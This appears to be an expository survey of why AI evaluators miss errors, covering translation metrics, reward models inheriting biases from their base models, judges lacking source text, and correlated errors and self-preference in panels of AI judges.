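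An encoder normally computes the same features each time it processes the same picture. If a model answers a question about the picture correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, the encoder has probably kept the necessary detail, unless the correct answers were lucky guesses. Collecting several verdicts on the same picture could help a judge that makes errors of this kind, but it can't recover a detail that the encoder didn't pass on.

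## Reward models and text judges: what the base model contributes

Text evaluators rarely lose a detail completely, because a language model almost always gives different texts different features. But the base model, the pretrained language model an evaluator is built from, can still distort the score. It may encode an important difference too weakly, or favor some answers before anyone trains it to judge. Researchers first found such effects in metrics for translation and text generation, and later in reward models.

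### Wrong numbers and names in translations

COMET is a machine translation metric built on XLM-R, a language model that learned from text in many languages. XLM-R turns the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation into features, and a regression layer turns those into a score. Its developers fitted COMET to human ratings of translations.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's weaknesses by letting it choose translations. For each source sentence $x$, a translation model produced a set $S$ of 100 random candidates. Each candidate $h_i$ then got its average COMET score $u$, with every candidate in the set taking a turn as the reference:

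$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h_j \in S} u(x, h_i, h_j)$$

The candidate translation with the highest average score won, so if COMET misses a certain kind of error, translations with that error should win too often. In one case, the German source gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band, and the winning translation gave 1980. When the winners were chosen with BLEU, an older formula that counts matching word sequences, 4.4% of numbers were wrong. The error rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

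Amrhein and Sennrich then edited one item at a time in good translations and measured how far the score of the 2020 version fell. For translations from German to English, the average falls were:

| Edit | Number | Person's name | Ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one digit or letter | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| Replace the whole item | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |

For comparison, the scores of two good human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so ordinary variation in wording can easily outweigh a wrong number. Scores fell further when COMET had correct human references, but the order was the same. COMET is still weakly sensitive to wrong numbers. In an earlier test by other researchers, it usually scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers.

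COMET may react too weakly to wrong numbers and names because its training data contained too few such errors. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained it on the original 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 translations with deliberately wrong numbers and names, which they gave lower ratings. When they lowered these ratings the most, COMET became more sensitive to several of these errors than to the same edits in nouns, but it still reacted too weakly to a single changed digit. They suspect that XLM-R, COMET's base model, learned very similar features for different numbers and for different rare names, which would be hard to undo afterwards. That would fit Jaiswal and colleagues' finding that the hidden states of other language models differ little when only a number changes.

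Retraining fixed only part of the problem, so the backbone may be responsible for the rest. Amrhein and Sennrich did not test this by building COMET on a different backbone and training it on the same ratings. The human raters may also have been too lenient about wrong numbers, in which case some of the fault lies in the original data. The experiments cover only English and German.

*ACES* (2022) extended this kind of testing to 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of translation problem in 146 language pairs. It advised developers to add language-specific information beyond what multilingual features like XLM-R's provide. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (*ACES*, 2023) tested newer metrics on the same test set and found no clear winner. They called for careful work on how much multilingual features influence the scores.

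### Changing the language model inside a text metric

For metrics that score generated text, researchers have run the swap. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged good texts in known ways and checked whether the scores fell. One of the metrics was MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, much as FID does for images. It takes its features from the last token of each text. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in each of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, which were about 256 tokens long, and calculated MAUVE with two different backbones:

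| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

Nonsense at the start of a text barely changed the MAUVE score when the backbone was GPT-2, the default. With RoBERTa, nonsense anywhere in the text had a large effect on the score. The formula was the same, so the blind spot depends on the backbone. He et al. also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, and found that GPT-2 drew mostly on nearby tokens. Its features at the last token contained little information about the beginning of the text.

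The readout also contributed. MAUVE uses only the last token's features, and a readout that used every position might have caught the early errors. RoBERTa's result may also be an overreaction, since only ten tokens in each paragraph were wrong. Changing the backbone did not remove every fault. When He and colleagues shuffled sentence order, MAUVE failed with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It passed with ELECTRA, which was trained to detect replaced words, but this version penalized missing articles and prepositions unusually heavily.

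A base model can also bias a metric toward text from its own family. Some metrics score a text by how probable a language model considers it. He et al. generated texts with small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and the small and medium versions each scored their own texts highest. OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another family, ranked the texts by generator size, as expected. In a second experiment, they trained four models from two families, BART and T5, on the same news summaries and used each model both to write and to score. All four gave their own summaries the highest average score. This is close to circular, because a model tends to write text it considers probable, and these metrics give such text high scores.

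Other failures had nothing to do with the backbone. BERTScore compares the features of a summary's words with those of a reference, and its score often didn't fall when He and colleagues cut off the end of a summary. The remaining text matched the reference better than the full summary had, which canceled out the penalty for missing content. ROUGE, a word-matching formula with no neural network, failed the same test.

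### Reward models and the greatest thing ever

Reward models show a clearer influence of the base model, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking from best to worst, including revealing answers that sampling could miss.

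Some of the same researchers had introduced the method a year earlier and noticed an odd difference between two reward models. One developer had trained both on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma, Google's family of open language models, and the other from Llama, Meta's family. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom".

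To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four started from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To limit computation, they scored only nouns from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure the broad concerns of agency, which covers individual goals (words such as "success" and "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships (words such as "love" and "family").

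When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which would not happen if the models simply scored certain words higher in any context. The families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. If two bell curves are 0.4 standard deviations apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds one from the lower about 61% of the time.

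These leanings are relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models, and ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, so these differences may reflect the words themselves more than a value.

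### The same lean in the original language models

If the lean comes from the base model, it should exist before preference training. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the first dictionary as answers to the same questions. The same difference between the families appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

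They also compared the two families over the whole shared vocabulary, by treating the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Suppose that developers train a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ on a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The best possible result is a model $\pi_r$ with

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

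where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Taking logarithms shows that $\log \pi_r - \log \pi_{\text{base}}$ equals the reward multiplied by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. The difference in log probability between any two models therefore corresponds to a reward that would turn one into the other.

In practice, this difference is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the log probabilities differ by 6.9, although the token is irrelevant. Christian and colleagues solved this by multiplying the difference by the average probability:

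$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ is the probability under Llama. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

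### How much preference data it takes to remove the lean

The ten reward models came from several developers, so their training differed in many ways. For a fair comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same preference data and settings and the usual Bradley–Terry loss for both, and repeated the search after every 1,000 training steps.

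When the Gemma-based and Llama-based models were trained on about 77,000 preferences, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few thousand steps as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and had not closed by the end.

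Christian and colleagues also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a different collection. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data and had nearly closed at about 100,000 preferences. The choice of collection made little difference.

Two other comparisons show more durable gaps. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, favored communion words even more than the Gemma-based ones did. They still differed from both other families after 100,000 preferences, and training on the set of 77,000 did not narrow the gap at all. In the second comparison, a pair of reward models that other developers had built on Llama and Gemma still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences. Their training included an extra term that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the backbone's bias toward certain words.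 Nobody has trained a matching pair without the term, so the effect of the amount of data can't be separated from the effect of the training method.

In the controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Training all of the base model's parameters on the same data might remove more of the bias that the reward model inherits from it.

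### What a value lean says about blind spots

Christian and colleagues ran two of the three tests of inheritance. They changed the base model while keeping the preference data the same, and they found the same bias in the base models before reward training. They did not run the third test, fitting new readouts to frozen features, which would show whether the bias is built into the features or is only the starting point for training.

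There is good evidence that reward models inherit something from their base models, but here it is a tendency to favor some answers over others, not an invariance. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" does distinguish between the two. There is also no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so the tendency is an error only relative to the judgment of particular people.

The lean a reward model inherits from its base model still matters for the people who supplied the preferences. If two reward models trained on the same comparisons rank the same answers in opposite orders, at least one of them disagrees with any single ranking those people might have. The models probably differ because the comparisons don't determine how to rank those answers. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the pairs in the data, and few of those pairs force a choice between freedom and love, so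 the base model's existing tendency decides which one the reward model favors. That would also explain why more data reduces the lean.

A blind spot could survive in the same way. If no pair in the preference data penalizes a subtle flaw, nothing in training pushes the model to give more weight to the features that reveal it. This is an analogy that Christian and colleagues did not test. Agency and communion are dimensions of value, and a reward model's bias toward either one does not predict whether it will detect a false date or a gap in an argument.

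One-word answers are also much shorter than the paragraphs that reward models normally score. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of a few tokens, which reduces this concern a little. Christian and colleagues expect the lean to carry over to language models trained on these rewards, because the highest-scoring answers differ, but they did not train one to check.

### Rewrites that change the score but not the meaning

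Many errors in reward models are more likely to come from something other than the base model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the test items from RewardBench, each of which pairs a prompt with a better and a worse response. They used 28 kinds of alteration, none of which should change which response is better. Some were artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech recognition mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that name the better response.

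All the models lost accuracy, and under some changes they scored below chance. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the leaderboard order is fragile. These failures are a form of excess sensitivity, like that of LPIPS to small shifts.

In every math item in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%. The scores of correct solutions fell and those of wrong ones rose, so the scores had depended partly on whether the answer was boxed.

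Wu and colleagues blame overfitting to accidental patterns in the training data, which is plausible because preference datasets are usually small. They also found that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the damage, even with the same base model. This is effectively a retraining test, and the result suggests that training is at least part of the cause.

The other two tests are missing. The ten reward models started from Llama, Gemma and InternLM, and all were brittle, so the weakness isn't specific to one family. But the models also differed in size and training data, and all three families could share the same tendency. A base model trained on many correct solutions with boxed answers might favor the box before any training on preference data. One could test this by comparing the probabilities that the original language models assign to the same solution in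 the two formats.

### Errors that a judge has no way of seeing

An AI judge can also miss an error because it lacks the necessary evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions from passages it looks up. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages didn't say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the passages as well, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

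The factoring argument applies here to the input, before the backbone processes it, because the answer would be worded the same way whether or not the passages contained a price. A judge that sees only the answer has to guess from general knowledge whether they did.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect by giving each of three judges the same instructions with and without the source document. On 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported, the judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.) The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was far less accurate than the cheapest judge with it.

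Measuring the effect is harder when judges write free-form complaints, because someone has to decide whether a complaint refers to the error that human annotators marked. Kumar and colleagues used two rules on 562 marked errors in 400 answers. Under the generous rule, a small language model decides whether the complaint identifies the error. Under the strict rule, the complaint counts if the text it quotes overlaps with the marked passage. The share of errors found was:

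| Matching rule | Judge without the source | Judge with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Generous: a model decides | 65% | 91% |
| Strict: quoted text overlaps | 95% | 92% |

The large benefit under the generous rule disappears under the strict one, probably because judges without the source flag most of the text whether or not it contains errors. In answers with no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text, compared with 25% to 57% for judges with the source. A judge that flags most of an answer is likely to flag any real mistake too, and the strict rule gives credit for that.

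The generous rule depends on the model that applies it, so Kumar and colleagues checked it in two ways. When they paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, the model accepted only 3 of 300. When a model from another developer repeated the matching on a sample of the complaints, it accepted 65% without the source and 91% with it, compared with 67% and 91% for the original model. The labeled claims are still the safer evidence because they require no matching.

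Giving a judge the source text sometimes prevents false alarms. On sentences from news summaries, a judge without the article caught 93% of the errors but also flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, it caught slightly fewer errors but flagged only 31% of the correct sentences. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct human-written summary alongside the article, the false-alarm rate rose to 70%, probably because the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

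Changing the judge made little difference, while supplying the source made a large one, so the experiment identifies missing evidence as a cause, rather than inheritance. Even with the source, the judges were well short of perfect. On one set of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, so the judge made little use of it. The base model could still be responsible for the remaining errors, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

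### Judges of mathematical proofs

A proof contains nearly everything a judge needs, so missing evidence is less likely to explain a judge's errors. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. A team of 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven AI judges also graded them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

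The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed a similar share, 74.1%, but it accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, the lowest rate among the seven judges. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the failed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

The judges' scores were sometimes higher than the experts' and sometimes lower. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher on average, but in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps without a written derivation, and that the judges penalize the omission.

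Gonzalez and colleagues ran the readout test on GPT-5.2 Pro by giving it two rubrics. The first required logical soundness and allowed steps that any expert would consider trivial. The second also penalized proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between the model's scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 with the first rubric to 0.67 with the second. The researchers conclude that the model's existing standard of rigor affects its scores more than the instructions do.

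That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The second rubric was stricter about which theorems a proof may use, but it didn't tell the judge how to find logical gaps. The experts also graded only by the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second one perfectly might have agreed with them less. A better test would use instructions that target the errors the judges missed. However, asking for a pass or fail did not remove the leniency, so the scoring scale did not cause it.

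Gonzalez and colleagues also looked for other explanations. Judges hardly favored proofs from their own model family, with differences between −0.014 and +0.033, unlike the probability-based metrics that He and colleagues tested. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX formatting (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

Nobody has run the other two tests of inheritance on these judges. The seven models differ in size, pretraining and later training all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the base model's effect. Llama 4 Maverick's leniency could come from pretraining, from later training that rewarded agreeable answers, or from an inability to follow the harder proofs. To separate the first two explanations, researchers could give the model's pretrained version pairs of sound and flawed proofs and check whether it already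 assigns them similar probabilities.

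## Why a panel of judges can share one blind spot

Developers who don't want to rely on one AI judge can ask several and take a majority vote. They hope that if one model has a blind spot, the others will outvote it. The argument goes like this:

1. Each judge is right more often than it is wrong.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so knowing that one judge is wrong about an item doesn't help predict whether another is.
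3. A majority is therefore wrong less often than a single judge, and adding judges makes it more reliable.

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 describes how a majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 98.0% of the time. But if all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Most real panels fall between these two extremes.

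### How many votes a panel is worth

Give each judge an error score for an item, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each of the $k$ judges' scores has variance $v$ and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left(kv + k(k-1)\rho v\right) = \frac{v}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\rho\right).$$

The term $kv$ comes from the judges' own variances, and the other term from the covariances between them. With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

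$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, all $k$ votes count in full, and if it is 1, the panel is worth one vote. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges are worth about two votes. The formula describes how much the panel's average error varies, which isn't enough to predict how often the majority is right.

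### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct. The average error correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes.

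All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. "Contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong answers on these pairs, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. The judges therefore shared a bias, and didn't just find the same pairs confusing.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets and estimated how accurate each panel would have been with independent errors:

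| Task | Effective votes | Majority, if errors were independent | Actual majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

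The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. More elaborate voting rules, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and one from judges whose errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reported a similar result on seven grading tasks, where no panel using the median grade clearly beat its most accurate member.

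But developers often don't know which judge is best, and finding out takes labeled examples. On the first task, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the majority was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli points out that earlier work favorable to panels compared them with the average judge.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

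Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, which would fit blind spots inherited from a common backbone. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Comparing agreement between strong and weak models requires a correction, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure for this called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

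$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, and each question has $m$ options, it is

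$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

Two models that each put 90% probability on the correct option of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their CAPA is 0.46. For two models that each put 50% on the correct option, chance agreement is 33.3%, so an actual agreement of 60% gives a CAPA of 0.40. By CAPA, the two pairs are about equally similar, although their raw agreement differs by 30 percentage points.

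Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models whose CAPA with that judge was higher. The correlation averaged 0.84, and after controlling for each model's accuracy it remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

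A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. If this continues, panels will become less independent as their members improve. But all of this evidence is correlational. To show that similarity causes the favoritism, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

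Newer judges show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Five smaller open models averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20.

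### Shared training or hard questions

Judges can make the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common except the questions. If some questions are hard for every model, errors will cluster on them. A multiple-choice question may also have one especially plausible wrong option, which would raise agreement above the random baseline that Kim and colleagues used.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for this. It sets the probability that model $j$ handles item $i$ correctly to

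$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option gets its own difficulty. With difficulty included, the leftover correlations between models shrank a lot, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

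This is the best evidence against the claim that models share errors because of something in the models themselves. But Jo and colleagues also show how the method can hide real dependence. It estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the affected questions look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, but correlations among them appeared once the analysis included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the leaderboard data which explanation is right.

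A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models avoids this problem. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who labeled each item, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the first task, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. Kohli also estimated that ten randomly drawn human labels per item are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Because the draws for any one item are independent, all of this loss comes from differences between items. It corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges on the same tasks. Difficulty for people therefore explains part of the judges' correlation but not most of it. Some items may still be hard for language models but easy for people, possibly because the models had similar training.

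Hossain and colleagues adjusted for item difficulty, which they measured using the smaller open models. After this adjustment, the average correlation among the strongest models on RewardBench barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is weaker evidence, because the items that weak models fail may not be the ones that are hard for strong models.

Wrong answer keys are another possible cause of shared errors. The three strongest judges in that study were marked wrong on about 8% of the RewardBench items. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a quarter of the judges' apparent errors could be correct verdicts, and all three judges would share them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that label errors were not the main cause of shared errors, but it tested 15 models on a different task, making rough numerical estimates.

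Correlated verdicts are redundant whether the correlation comes from hard questions or from similar training, so its cause does not matter for counting votes. The cause does matter for deciding whether judges inherit their errors from their backbones. The evidence about model families is mixed. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. If backbones are responsible, much of the effect must come from what different developers' backbones have in common, such as overlapping training text.

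### Judges that favor their own answers

The model most similar to a judge is the judge itself, and in 2024 *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that language models rated their own news summaries above those written by other models and by people. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognizing their own summaries strengthened or weakened this preference to match, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

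A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* proposed a simpler explanation. To grade an answer, a judge in effect answers the question again and checks whether the two answers match. A model usually gives the same answer twice, so it will approve its own mistakes whether or not it recognizes the text.

Questions with checkable answers help to separate bias from good judgment. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But on math problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved incorrectly and another model had solved correctly, Qwen still chose its own solution 86% of the time.

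*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) added a control to self-preference tests by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, so most of it was poor judgment on questions the judge couldn't answer. A smaller preference for the judge's own text remained. Results were similar when both models gave the same wrong answer, so agreement on the answer probably doesn't explain the remaining preference.

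Writing style may partly explain why a judge prefers its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, and its preference for that answer fell. They then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, and the preference rose again. Since the answers no longer differed in style, the judge apparently chose the one whose content it agreed with.

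The preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four model families on responses by other models. Each family's responses received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges.

Tokens in same-family responses were, on average, about twice as probable to the judge, and adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also found that AI judges favor predictable text more than people do, whoever wrote it. A judge could plausibly inherit this bias from its backbone, which produces the probabilities, as in the probability-based metrics that He and colleagues tested. But models in a family also share later training, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found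 no family preference in a test with three answer generators.

### Reward models that differ only in pretraining

Judges from different companies differ in too many ways to show what the backbone contributes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a much better controlled experiment with reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed, and got 25 reward models per task and size.

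The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed more when one of them had to pick the best of many responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one choosing tended to overrate its choice too, while those from other runs scored it clearly lower. The preference data were the same for both groups, so some of the errors must come from the pretraining run.

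Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose summaries. For the largest size, they measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original summarizing model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

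A larger reward model trained on the same preferences decided the winners, so it might share some of the panels' errors. On summaries, PaLM 2, a separate language model used as a judge, also favored the panel with different pretraining seeds. On a set of assistant conversations, the difference between the two kinds of panel was not significant.

Hossain and colleagues saw a similar effect in judges. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 votes.

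Different pretraining seeds did not remove all the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average reward from five reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The individual models rewarded the same habits, so averaging them didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models make similar errors on text far from their training data. All five still had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data, any of which could be responsible for the remaining errors.

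### When a panel still helps

A panel can correct a blind spot that only a minority of its members have. If two of nine judges miss a type of error, the other seven can outvote them, but if five miss it, the majority is wrong even if the other four are certain. The average correlation between judges doesn't show which case applies. Hossain and colleagues found that when only a small group of judges shared an error, the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

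Asking the same model several times adds little, because voting can cancel random variation between attempts but not a mistake the model makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that errors in repeated verdicts from the same model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for small Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

Combining strong and weak models gives a panel more independent information. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and the small open ones. On RewardBench, adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only the three most accurate judges reached 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the strong judges had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate of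 those tested, at 71.3%. Adding different judges therefore helps most when they are not much worse than the others.

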